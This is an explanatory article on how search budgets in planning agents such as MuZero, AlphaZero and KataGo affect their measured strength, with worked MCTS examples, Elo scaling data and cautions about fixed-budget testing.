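# Search budget and planning depth in model-based AI agents, and what a fixed-budget test can miss

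## What is a search budget, and how does it change what an agent does?

A model-based agent predicts the results of its possible actions before it takes one. The best-known examples play board games. AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built for chess, shogi and Go, looks at hundreds of possible continuations before each move. The search budget is the amount of computation that such an agent may use for one decision. Whoever runs the agent can raise or lower this budget at any time after training without changing the weights (the numbers that training stored in the neural network). An agent with the same weights can therefore play at many strengths, and a test at a single budget measures only one of them.

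### The parts of a planning agent

To look ahead, an agent needs a model, which predicts what follows from an action. AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules of each game, which amount to a perfect model. Its successor, MuZero, has to learn its model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the three functions that make up this model. The first turns what the agent observes (a Go board, an Atari screen) into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and an imagined action and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value. The functions are trained only to predict reward, policy and value correctly, so the hidden state need not resemble the real board.

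The policy network estimates how likely each available action is to be the best. Julian Schrittwieser, one of MuZero's creators, compares it in *MuZero Intuition* (2020) to a human player's first guess after glancing at a position. The value function estimates how well things will go from a given state. In a board game, this is the chance of winning, and in a game with points, it is the expected sum of future rewards. An agent could play tolerably with either alone. The planner combines both with the model to compare possible futures and pick an action.

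Agents differ in when they use their model. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separates decision-time planning, which uses the model to select actions, from background planning, which uses it to update a policy. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience, uses background planning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts it with planners that search afresh at every step. A Dreamer-style agent trains its policy on imagined futures, and afterwards the policy acts directly, which takes little compute. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent no longer needs its world model once training ends. When the agent runs this way, it has no search budget for a tester to raise.

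MuZero plans by searching, both during training and when it plays. In training, the search results become targets for its policy network. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero among the notable decision-time planners, but the search during play is optional. Hamrick and colleagues ran a variant that searches throughout training but samples its actions directly from the policy network at test time. Anyone could turn the search back on with the same weights, so whether an agent plans depends partly on how someone chooses to run it.

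*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a looser definition of decision-time planning that does not require an explicit world model, so a network could count as planning within its own layers. Such a network has no separate search procedure with a simulation count that a tester could increase.

### One simulation, step by step

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The root is the present state, every other node is a predicted state, and the edges are actions. For each edge, the search keeps a visit count $N$, a mean value $Q$ of what it has found below that edge, and a prior $P$, which is the policy network's probability for the action. It also stores the predicted reward and next state to avoid recomputing them. A simulation is one pass from the root to a new node, and it has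 three stages.

The first stage is selection. Starting from the root, the search follows at each state the action with the highest score. Write $N_a$ for the visits to action $a$, and $N_{\text{all}}$ for the visits to all the actions from that state together. The score of $a$ is then

$$Q_a + c\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N_a}, \qquad \text{where } c = c_1 + \ln\left(1+\frac{N_{\text{all}}+1}{c_2}\right)$$

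$Q_a$ is the search's running estimate of how good the action is, and the term added to it is an exploration bonus. The bonus is proportional to the prior, grows roughly with the square root of all visits to the state, and shrinks each time the search tries the action. The search therefore tries actions with a high prior from the policy network early, while the bonus for a neglected action rises slowly until the search tries that action too. Schrittwieser and colleagues set $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$. With so large a $c_2$, the logarithm hardly matters in a short search, as *MuZero Intuition* notes, and the exploration constant $c$ is about 1.25. The logarithm adds 0.04 to it at 800 visits and about 0.7 at 20,000 visits, which gives the prior noticeably more weight in very long searches.

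Expansion begins when the search reaches an action it has not tried from that state. The model predicts the reward and the next hidden state, the network computes a policy and a value for that state, and the search adds it to the tree as a new node. Each edge out of the new node starts with $N = 0$ and $Q = 0$. Only this stage calls the network, once per simulation, so the number of simulations is a fair measure of the compute used.

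In the last stage, backup, the search goes back along the path it took and updates every edge. For each edge, it adds the predicted rewards between that edge and the new node to the new node's value, discounting the terms that lie further ahead, and averages the total into $Q$. If an edge has $Q = 0.5$ after three visits and the new estimate is 0.9, its $Q$ becomes 0.6 after the fourth visit. In chess and Go, there are no rewards before the end of the game and no discount, so the new estimate is just the new node's value.

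The search repeats this until the budget runs out (800 simulations per move for MuZero in board games, 50 in Atari games). In greedy play, the agent then takes the most-visited action at the root. In exploratory play, it samples an action with probabilities that depend on the visit counts. Visit counts are more reliable than $Q$ because one unusually high estimate can give an action a high $Q$ after a single visit, while an action gathers many visits only if its value stays high as the search continues.

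As the number of simulations goes to infinity, MCTS provably converges on the optimal policy in single-agent problems, and on the correct value of the game in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The proof assumes that the search has a correct model, and it doesn't establish what happens at 100 simulations.

### Two actions, one set of weights

An agent's choice can depend heavily on its search budget, as an invented example shows. An agent must choose between actions A and B. Its policy network gives A a prior of 0.9 and B a prior of 0.1, but A is worth 0.5 and B is worth 0.6, so the network favors the worse action. For simplicity, every visit to an action returns its true value, the exploration constant stays at 1.25, and an unvisited action counts as value 0, as in MuZero. In a game where 0 means a loss and 1 a win, this convention treats every unvisited action as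 a certain loss.

The first simulation goes to A. (Both scores are zero at that point; say the prior breaks the tie.) After $N$ simulations that have all gone to A, the two scores are

$$\text{A: } 0.5 + \frac{1.125\sqrt{N}}{1+N} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.125\sqrt{N}$$

At $N = 16$, A scores 0.76 and B scores 0.50. At $N = 30$, the scores are 0.699 and 0.685. B first passes A at $N = 31$, by a few ten-thousandths, so the 32nd simulation is the first to examine B. The search finds a value of 0.6 where it had assumed 0, and the next five simulations also go to B.

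B has still not won. From here on the search shares out its visits so that the two scores stay roughly level, and because A's prior is nine times as large, level scores at first mean far more visits for A. B catches up when both actions have $N/2$ visits and the remaining difference in bonus equals the difference in value:

$$\frac{1.25\,(0.9-0.1)\sqrt{N}}{1+N/2} = 0.6-0.5$$

The solution is $N \approx 396$.

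| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 31 | 0 | A |
| 100 | about 75 | about 25 | A |
| 200 | about 127 | about 73 | A |
| 400 | about 200 | about 200 | changing over |
| 800 | about 300 | about 500 | B |

With the same weights, an agent picks the worse action when a tester allows 100 simulations and the better one when the tester allows 800.

The stretch below 400 is the more worrying part for a tester. Budgets of 25, 50, 100 and 200 all lead to the same choice and the same score of 0.5. A graph of those four results is perfectly flat, yet one more doubling brings the agent to the point of changing its mind. (In exploratory play the change would be gradual, with B chosen about a quarter of the time at 100 simulations and a bit over 60% of the time at 800.)

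The crossover comes after roughly $(2 \times 1.25 \times \text{difference in priors} / \text{difference in value})^2$ simulations, provided the search has examined both actions by then. Halving the difference in value to 0.05 moves it to about 1,600. If B's prior is only 0.01, the search first examines B after about 1,800 simulations, so a test limited to 800 never examines it. The initial value given to unvisited actions has little effect on the crossover. If B started at 0.5 instead of 0, the search would try it after about nine simulations, but the crossover would stay near 400 because the search would have measured both actions by then. When Hamrick and colleagues computed training targets, giving unvisited actions a value of zero worked better than using the value function's estimate. They suggest this is probably because the prior already rates most of those actions as unlikely.

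### Planning without a tree

Tree search suits problems with a short list of possible actions. A robot arm's actions vary continuously, and many planners for problems with continuous actions use the cross-entropy method (CEM). CEM samples a batch of complete action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, fits a distribution to the best few, and samples a new batch from it. After a set number of rounds, the plan is the average of the final distribution. The agent carries out some or all of the plan, then searches again from its new state.

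LeWM, the agent that Maes and colleagues built, samples 300 action sequences per round and keeps the 30 whose predicted end states are closest to the goal. It uses no policy network or value function. It may not find the best plan, because the cross-entropy method (CEM) can settle on a decent group of plans and miss a better one.

### What "the budget" can refer to

A report on a planning agent often gives one number for its search. That number may be any of the following:

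- simulations per decision, in a tree search
- a depth limit, which is the furthest step into the future that the tree may reach
- breadth, which is how many different actions the planner considers for its next move
- candidate sequences times refinement rounds, in CEM
- seconds per move

Some of these constrain one another and some are independent. The number of simulations fixes the number of network evaluations. It also caps the depth, since 50 simulations cannot build a tree more than 50 steps deep. Within that cap, the search can use its simulations on one long line or on many short ones. Hamrick and colleagues set the depth limit separately, training agents with limits of one, two, three and five steps, and with no limit, at the same number of simulations.

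Conversely, a tight depth limit makes extra simulations nearly useless. With five actions per state and a limit of two steps, the tree can hold only 5 + 25 = 30 nodes. Once it is full, further simulations compute nothing new and only shift the visit counts, until the result approaches that of an exhaustive search to the same depth. A tester who raises the simulation count under such a limit will see performance level off, and could easily mistake that level for the best the model's weights can achieve.

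In plain MuZero, the selection formula determines breadth, and in the two-action example the first 31 simulations all went to one action. Other planners fix breadth in advance. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) builds on two of them, Sampled MuZero and Gumbel MuZero. Sampled MuZero draws a small set of candidate actions from a proposal distribution and searches only among those. Gumbel MuZero also limits the candidates. *MiniZero* (2023) describes how it draws $k$ actions, favouring those with high priors, and divides $n$ simulations among them in phases, dropping the worse half after each phase. With 16 candidates and 64 simulations in four equal phases, every candidate gets one simulation in the first phase, and the last two get eight each in the fourth. Considering $k$ actions takes at least $k$ simulations, but a larger $n$ adds no candidates, so an action that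 isn't drawn gets no simulations on that move.

*How Much Planning Is Enough?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines the budget for CEM as the total number of action sequences that the planner scores for one plan. Maes and colleagues used 300 sequences per round for 30 rounds, a budget of 9,000, when they tested LeWM on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. On their other tasks they allowed ten rounds, a budget of 3,000. The total doesn't show how the sequences are divided among rounds. A planner that scores 3,000 sequences in each of three rounds also has a budget of 9,000, but it has only three chances to narrow its sampling instead of 30.

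The product also leaves out the length of the sequences. LeWM plans five model steps ahead, so 9,000 sequences require 45,000 predicted steps. Doubling the length would double the number of predicted steps, but the budget would still be counted as 9,000. More simulations usually let a tree grow deeper, whereas adding CEM sequences never makes the agent plan further ahead.

Two agents with equal budgets per decision can differ severalfold in computation per minute of play if one plans more often than the other. Each of LeWM's model steps covers five steps in the environment, and the agent carries out its whole plan before it searches again. One search serves 25 environment steps, or 360 scored sequences per environment step. In MuZero's Atari tests, the agent searched at every fourth time step and repeated the chosen action in between.

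Users notice the seconds per move, but this measure of the budget is the least informative about the search. A planner can run more simulations in ten seconds on a faster chip or with better code. Li and colleagues found that LeWM-type planners re-encode the same observation and goal in every round. Storing those encodings made one planner 2.45 times as fast at 30 rounds without changing the actions it selected. It evaluated the same number of sequences in less than half the time.

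KataGo, an open-source Go program, has settings for many of these details. Its example settings file, *gtp_example.cfg*, has separate limits for playouts, visits and time. Playouts are the new simulations on the current turn, while visits also include the part of the previous turn's tree that still applies. If 50 nodes of an old tree survive the opponent's reply, a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new simulations, while a limit of 200 playouts allows all 200 and leaves a tree of 250. Another option lets the program keep searching during the opponent's turn. By default, KataGo also cuts its search short when it is overwhelmingly ahead, to make it more pleasant for people to play against, and the file includes advice to turn this off for controlled matches. A tester who records "500 visits" without checking these options may misreport how much the program searched.

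### Measuring strength with Elo

Plotting performance against budget takes a scale for performance. On robotic tasks the success rate will do. For games between two players the usual scale is Elo, on which only differences between ratings have a meaning. If player $a$ has rating $e(a)$ and player $b$ has rating $e(b)$, then

$$p(a \text{ defeats } b) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(e(b)-e(a))/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each player a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 100 points raises that to 64%, 200 points to 76%, 400 to 91% and 1,000 to 99.7%. Where draws are possible, people commonly count each one as half a win and read the percentage as an expected score. In *MuZero*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) compare a gap of more than 1,000 points to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional.

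Tournament ratings are more useful than raw win rates when a search budget varies over a wide range. As the budget grows, an agent soon wins nearly every game against a single fixed opponent, so its win rate stops showing further improvement. Its rating can keep rising if the tournament includes many players of different strengths.

An Elo rating also applies to a set of weights run at a particular search budget. The 2019 MuZero paper computed its ratings from a tournament at 800 simulations per move and allowed the baseline players 100 milliseconds per move. Changing either allowance changes the ratings, even without retraining.

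### The capability curve

A capability curve is performance as a function of the search budget, with the weights held fixed. A fixed-budget test measures one point on it. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) gives a small example, comparing several planners at four budgets each on TwoRoom, a task in which the agent must find its way through a door into the next room. LeWM succeeded 40% of the time at all four budgets, while HWM went from 7% to 33% as its planning time grew. Testing LeWM at any one of these budgets would have given its success rate at the other three, but testing HWM only at the smallest would have missed more than three-quarters of the success rate it reached at the largest with the same weights.

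People who test language models have met the same problem. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting scores over a range of computation, to separate results that have nearly levelled off from what it calls "budget-censored lower bounds". The phrase fits HWM's 7% well. It would not fit every planner, because calling a score a lower bound assumes that more search does no harm. Li and colleagues explicitly avoid that assumption in their method for choosing budgets. Hamrick and colleagues found one game, a simplified Pac-Man, in which MuZero's results got worse with more simulations.

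A score at one search budget is a lower bound on what an agent's weights can do, but not necessarily on what the agent will score at a larger budget. If an agent scores 60% at 100 simulations, then, sampling error aside, its weights are capable of at least 60%, since anyone who has them can also run them at 100 simulations. If the capability curve rises between 100 and 10,000 simulations, 60% is also a lower bound on the score at 10,000, though possibly a very low one. If the curve falls, the score at 10,000 will be below 60%, and the result at 100 doesn't show how far below.

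More search can help or hurt the two-action agent, depending on whether its model is accurate. Suppose the model is wrong about B, so the search keeps finding a value of 0.6 when the real value is 0.4. Every number in the table stays the same, and the agent still switches to B at about 400 simulations, but the switch now lowers what it earns by 0.1 instead of raising it by 0.1. At 100 simulations, the agents with the correct and faulty models choose the same action, earn the same 0.5 and have identical visit counts.

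## How much stronger do board-game agents become with more search?

In board games, more search has made trained agents stronger in nearly every published measurement, often by hundreds of Elo points. The gain depends heavily on how much the agent already searches. Going from no search to a few hundred simulations can turn a mediocre player into an expert, while an agent that goes from 10,000 simulations to 100,000 may win only a few more games in every ten.

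### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's predecessor to AlphaZero, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament that included two versions of the program with the same trained network. One searched for five seconds before each move, while the other played whichever move the network rated most likely, without searching. The version with search was rated 5,185 Elo, and the network alone was rated 3,055.

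By the Elo formula, a 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 210,000 against the same network with five seconds of search. Nobody played that many games, and the two ratings are linked by results against programs of intermediate strength, so the exact gap depends on those programs.

Earlier versions of AlphaGo help to put the gap in perspective. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015, had a rating of 3,144 in the same tournament, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat the multiple world title-holder Lee Sedol in 2016, had 3,739. A tester who saw only the raw network would have placed it slightly below AlphaGo Fan. With search, the same weights were more than 1,400 points above AlphaGo Lee. (The raw network was no weakling, though. It came within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan, whose search ran on 176 GPUs, with one network evaluation per move.)

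These two ratings don't show how the gain was spread over the five seconds. During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds with a smaller network. At that speed, it could run about 20,000 simulations in five seconds, but the tournament network was twice as deep, so it presumably ran fewer.

### AlphaZero, Stockfish and the disputed match

AlphaZero also learned by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) plots its Elo against thinking time and compares it with two leading programs, Stockfish in chess and Elmo in shogi (Japanese chess). Both use alpha-beta search, an older method that examines far more positions and skips lines that cannot affect the final choice. AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than either program.

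In a 100-game match reported in the same paper, AlphaZero beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Each program had one minute per move. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, or roughly 4.8 million per move. It had used 800 simulations per move in training, so the match tested the trained network with about 6,000 times as much search per move.

Chess programmers quickly objected to the conditions. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* quotes Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, who called the results "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish normally saves time for critical positions, which it could not do with a fixed minute per move. Romstad wrote that DeepMind had also used a year-old version, with more parallel threads than anyone had properly tested and too little hash memory (where a program stores positions it has already examined). Chess for All Ages'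 *Stockfish in a Straitjacket* (2018) also objects that Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tablebases. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) objected that DeepMind had not released its code, so outsiders could not reproduce the result.

Some of the criticism was about hardware. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura thought that AlphaZero was running on a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had the equivalent of a laptop. AlphaZero's training did use 5,000 of Google's TPU chips, but it played the match on one machine with four. DeepMind (2018) later described a first-generation TPU as roughly as fast as an Nvidia Titan V, a graphics card on general sale, although the two designs are hard to compare.

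Most of the other complaints were in effect about Stockfish's search budget. If Romstad was right, Stockfish played the match with a search budget that made it weaker than it could have been.

DeepMind met most of these objections in a longer match, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues published in December 2018 in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer-chess championship it had won. Stockfish also had endgame tablebases and 32 GB of hash memory, up from 1 GB, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018). AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. In further matches, it beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

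AlphaZero was stronger, but Romstad had a point about the size of its lead. He had expected more draws under normal conditions, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%, while AlphaZero's lead fell from 100 Elo to about 52. The conditions may not fully explain these changes, since DeepMind had also updated AlphaZero between the matches.

### What the time-odds matches add

In a more direct test of search, also in the 2018 paper, Stockfish kept its full thinking time while AlphaZero received a fraction of it. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, while examining about one ten-thousandth as many positions. Pete reports that Stockfish outperformed AlphaZero only once it had 30 times as much thinking time.

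At equal time, AlphaZero led its opponent by 52 Elo, and the two programs would have been level if AlphaZero had between 1/10 and 1/30 of its opponent's time. Cutting AlphaZero's time by that much therefore lowered its strength by about 52 Elo, or only 11 to 16 points for each halving.

Draws make this figure look smaller. When 84% of the games are drawn, a player who wins all the rest leads by 56 Elo, so AlphaZero's 52 was close to the maximum for that share of draws. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in high-level chess compared with shogi or Go.

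In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo with equal time and 46% with a hundredth of Elmo's time. Ignoring draws, those results are equivalent to a lead of 406 Elo and a deficit of 28. The hundredfold increase in thinking time therefore raised AlphaZero's strength by about 434 Elo, or 65 per doubling, against an opponent whose budget stayed fixed.

The paper also follows one decision from a game against Stockfish, showing the search tree after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million. AlphaZero considers pushing one pawn but eventually pushes another. This is the same kind of reversal as in the two-action example, here in a real position and with a correct model of the rules.

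### MuZero: longer searches with a learned model

MuZero, which DeepMind published in November 2019, can make errors in a long search that AlphaZero cannot. Its search includes only legal moves from the current position, but deeper in the tree it may include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game.

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether this limits the benefit of longer searches in Go. In training, MuZero had used 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. They then gave the trained agent up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long and enough for around 80,000 simulations at the same speed. For comparison, they ran AlphaZero, which has a perfect simulator, with the same thinking times. MuZero matched it even in the longest searches. (In Atari games, extra search helped MuZero much less.)

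The result is more surprising because MuZero's training compared the model's predictions with real games over only five imagined steps. An 80,000-simulation search almost certainly follows its main lines much further, to depths at which training never checked the model directly.

The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the learned model, because MuZero and AlphaZero had different networks. MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero at 800 simulations, so a better policy or value function may have made up for some of its model's errors during longer searches. A cleaner test would run MuZero's network twice, once on its imagined states and once on the real board position at every node. The result still shows that a learned model can remain useful beyond the search budget used in training.

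### Jones's curves for Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the capability curve changes as an agent learns, which none of the studies above did. The agents played Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex takes little compute to study because its rules are simple and the board can be any size. An agent could learn to play perfectly on a 9×9 board in under three hours on one consumer graphics card.

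Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero agents of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, all with a search tree of 64 nodes, and saved 2,800 snapshots of their weights at different stages of training. To rate the snapshots, Jones played them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The strongest also played MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. Jones set perfect play to 0 Elo, so weaker players have negative ratings.

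Jones then kept the weights of selected 9×9 snapshots fixed and varied the search tree from 1 to 512 nodes. Each snapshot's Elo followed a sigmoid curve when plotted against the logarithm of the tree size. The curve is nearly flat at first, then rises steeply and finally levels off, and this regular shape can tempt people to extrapolate.

The rating curve can be smooth even though the agent's choice in a single position changes suddenly, as it did at about 400 simulations in the two-action example. A rating averages over thousands of positions, each with its own crossover point, so the sudden changes are spread across different budgets.

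The largest tree had only eight times as many nodes as the trees used in training, and most of the sweep, from 1 node to 64, was at or below the training budget. The Hex curves are therefore good evidence of what an agent loses with less search than it had in training, but weaker evidence of what happens far above that level. The AlphaZero and MuZero results cover much more of the range above the training budget, but with fewer agents.

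Jones's search also differed from MuZero's in using a modified selection method that needs far fewer nodes and an exploration constant of 1/16 instead of 1.25. A smaller constant gives the policy network's prior less influence, so the search can overrule it sooner. An agent with ordinary settings may therefore need a much larger budget to reach the steep part of the curve.

### Trading training for search

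Jones used the same data to estimate how much search can substitute for training. For each tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could reach the same Elo with about 15 times less compute at test time. For example, if agents need 450 units of test-time compute to reach some rating, agents with ten times as much training compute would need about 30 units, and agents with a hundred times as much would need about 2. The savings end when the search is down to a single node.

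Jones had expected test-time search to need much less compute than training, and was surprised by how easily compute for one could replace compute for the other. The paper's explanation is that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play across all the positions it might face.

This trade-off comes from the agents that reached each rating with the least compute, and those agents can have different networks. So 15 times more search may not improve a particular snapshot as much as ten times more training would have. If the snapshot is already on the flat upper part of its sigmoid, more search will barely improve it.

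Jones also found that agents gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training compute. This figure doesn't measure the benefit of more search, because all the agents behind it searched 64 nodes per move.

### Bigger networks or more simulations?

With a fixed amount of computation per move, an agent can run many simulations with a small network or a few with a large one. Neumann and Gros (2022) compared these options in Connect Four in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. Their main experiments, which also covered the board game Pentago, used up to 300 simulations per move in training and testing, so the scaling laws reported from those experiments describe network size and training compute.

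A separate experiment compared fully trained Connect Four agents using the same compute per move, so a network that needed ten times as much compute to evaluate got a tenth as many simulations. Larger networks still beat smaller ones despite having less search, but only up to a certain size, which increased with the total budget.

The extra simulations helped the small networks, since strength grew more slowly with network size than when every agent had 300 simulations. But the small networks were still weaker than the large ones, even though the smallest had up to a hundred times as many simulations as the largest. Raising the search budget of a weak network therefore may not be enough for it to catch up with a strong one.

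Playing strength in Connect Four also has an upper limit, because a solver program can play the game perfectly. At 300 simulations, the largest agents came within 10 Elo of that solver, so more search could have gained them little.

### Elo per doubling of search in 2026

Two chess studies from 2026 each tested a network with fixed weights over a wide range of search budgets. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, 2026), a white paper posted to a computer-chess forum in July, tested a small network trained on 394 million positions evaluated by Stockfish. Its rating was 2,448 without search, 2,734 with 800 simulations and 2,967 with 12,800.

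*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) reports ratings for a chess network trained through self-play with at most 800 simulations per move. At each search budget, the network played 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13, both limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Its rating rose from 1,658 without search to 2,456 at 100 simulations, 2,925 at 1,000, 3,114 at 10,000 and 3,251 at 100,000.

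Dividing each gain by the number of doublings makes the two studies easier to compare:

| Simulations per move | Study | Gain in Elo | Elo per doubling | Expected score with twice the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 800 | Alsakka | 338 | 113 | 66% |
| 100 to 1,000 | Braun | 469 | 141 | 69% |
| 800 to 12,800 | Alsakka | 233 | 58 | 58% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Braun | 189 | 57 | 58% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | Braun | 137 | 41 | 56% |

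Below about 1,000 simulations, each doubling of the search added more than 100 Elo in both studies. Above that, each doubling added 40 to 60. The last column shows what the formula predicts when an agent plays a copy of itself with half as much search.

A tenfold increase in search helps Braun's network less when the budget is already large. With 1,000 simulations against 100, the network's 469-point lead over itself would give it an expected score of 94%. With 100,000 against 10,000, its lead would be 137 points and its expected score 69%.

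Where the gain per doubling is constant, the expected score depends only on the ratio between the two budgets. Suppose each doubling adds $d$ Elo. The same weights with $m$ simulations then have the following expected score against themselves with $n$:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+(n/m)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha \approx \frac{d}{120}$$

Neumann and Gros use a formula of this form for network size and training compute. Applied to search, it implies that a large advantage requires much more search. To score 91% against a copy of itself, an agent needs about seven times as much search as the copy if each doubling adds 141 Elo, and about 120 times as much if each doubling adds 58.

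Both sets of measurements are noisy. Braun's 95% intervals extend about 50 points on either side of each rating. They are narrow enough to establish that the gain per doubling fell after 1,000 simulations, but not whether it fell again after 10,000. Alsakka describes a steady gain of about 55 points per doubling, with no sign of saturation up to 12,800 simulations. The overall rise is fairly convincing, but each step is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 76 to 115 points, so the true curve could be noticeably less steady.

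Braun's results at the largest search budgets may also understate what the weights can do. To save time, the program ran 4 simulations in parallel at the 10,000 budget and 16 at the 100,000 budget. It had to choose the path of each parallel simulation before the results of the others were in, which makes parallel simulations somewhat less useful than the same number run one after another. Draws are another possible reason for the smaller gains. In the final match, against the stronger opponent, 56 of the 100 games were drawn.

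Alsakka also varied the planning depth, using an alpha-beta search that looks a fixed number of moves ahead (counting each player's move separately). Looking two moves ahead gained 103 Elo over no search, four moves gained 238 and six gained 447, but a seventh brought no further improvement. MCTS kept improving with a larger budget, probably because it could look further ahead in the lines that mattered without searching every line as deeply.

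### Why the gains may not carry over to other opponents

Elo ratings summarize results within a particular group of players. The formula assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. Real players may not follow this pattern. Jones points out that Elo ratings can't predict who will win in rock-paper-scissors.

Self-play ratings can also mislead because all the players may have learned similar strategies. This matters especially when the players are copies of one network with different search budgets. The copy with more search can exploit mistakes that the other would have avoided by looking further ahead. But both use the same value function, so if it misjudges a certain type of position, search may not correct the error in either copy. An outside opponent might steer the game towards those positions, and extra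 search would then help less than the ratings suggest. It could also help more if the opponent tends to make tactical errors that deeper search can exploit.

Jones checked for such effects by playing every agent against a single top-rated one. The results were noisier, and tenfold more training added about 600 Elo instead of 500, but the overall pattern was the same. Neumann and Gros created outside opponents by adding different amounts of randomness to a Connect Four solver. When they rated their agents using only games involving these opponents, strength grew with network size at almost the same rate as before. Both checks support the ratings, but neither team varied the search budget in them, so they don't directly show that gains from search carry over.

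Braun's results come closer, since Stockfish has nothing to do with the network's training, but the agent's rating still depended on the opponent. At 100 simulations, it was 2,328 against one version of Stockfish and 2,456 against the other. Braun uses the rating from whichever opponent gave the closer match. With the other set of ratings, the gains per doubling are 149, 74 and 54 instead of 141, 57 and 41. They still shrink as the budget grows, but the middle one is almost a third larger.

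The choice of opponents had a much bigger effect in Alsakka's study. On an earlier scale, with a different set of Stockfish opponents, the network was rated about 2,150 without search and about 2,800 with it. Search therefore added about 650 Elo on that scale, while 800 simulations added 286 on the final scale. Alsakka warns that the rating method becomes unreliable when a player is stronger than all its opponents, and treats only comparisons on the same scale as dependable.

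Even on one scale, a rating can be too imprecise to detect an important difference. Alsakka tested a variant of MCTS that started with all the moves and gradually narrowed its search. With ratings accurate to within 89 points, the variant seemed as strong as ordinary MCTS and almost five times as fast. When the two played thousands of games against each other with matched openings, the variant was about 200 Elo weaker at the same number of simulations.

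## Does extra search help outside board games?

Outside board games, extra search has usually added little to a trained agent's score, and very large budgets have sometimes lowered it. On most of the video games and control tasks researchers have tried, MuZero's policy network alone does almost as well as the full agent with search. There are clear exceptions, and some of the results showing no gain come from games in which no amount of search could have raised the score.

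### MuZero on 57 Atari games

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on each of 57 Atari games with 50 simulations per search, then varied the number of simulations without retraining. They used human-normalized scores, which set random play at 0% and a human tester at 100%. The mean score across the games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell a little in much longer searches. In Go, much longer searches had continued to improve play.

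MuZero also played well with a single simulation, when it followed only its policy network. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that by the end of training the network had "learned to internalise the benefits of search".

However, an average over 57 games can hide large changes in individual games. MuZero's mean score was 4,999%, and three games (Time Pilot, Assault and Krull) contributed more than a quarter of the total. If a longer search doubled the score in Ms. Pacman and changed nothing else, the mean would rise by only about 1.3%. With 50 simulations, MuZero already got the highest possible scores in Pong (21), Boxing (100) and Breakout (864), so a longer search could not improve them. It scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are so rare that a longer search may not find any either.

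Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested a Ms. Pacman agent at several search budgets throughout its training. At every stage, the agent played better with search than with its policy network alone, though the gain was smaller than in Go.

### Search during training and search during play

MuZero uses search to produce the policy network's training targets, to pick the actions that generate its training data, and to pick actions when the trained agent plays. A tester can change only the last of these without retraining the agent.

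Hamrick and colleagues separated the three jobs by training several variants of MuZero on eight tasks. Two were the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, and a third was Minipacman, a simplified Pac-Man with a new maze in each episode. Two more were Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that a wrong push can make unsolvable, and 9×9 Go against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level. In the other three, the agent controlled a simulated body. It had to swing up and balance a double pendulum in Acrobot, run in Cheetah and stand up in Humanoid.

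In the results below, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of full MuZero on the same task.

| Variant | Source of learning targets | Actions in training | Actions at test time | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | one-step lookahead | policy network | policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | full search | policy network | policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | one-step lookahead | full search | policy network | 66.7% |
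| Learn+Data | full search | full search | policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100% |

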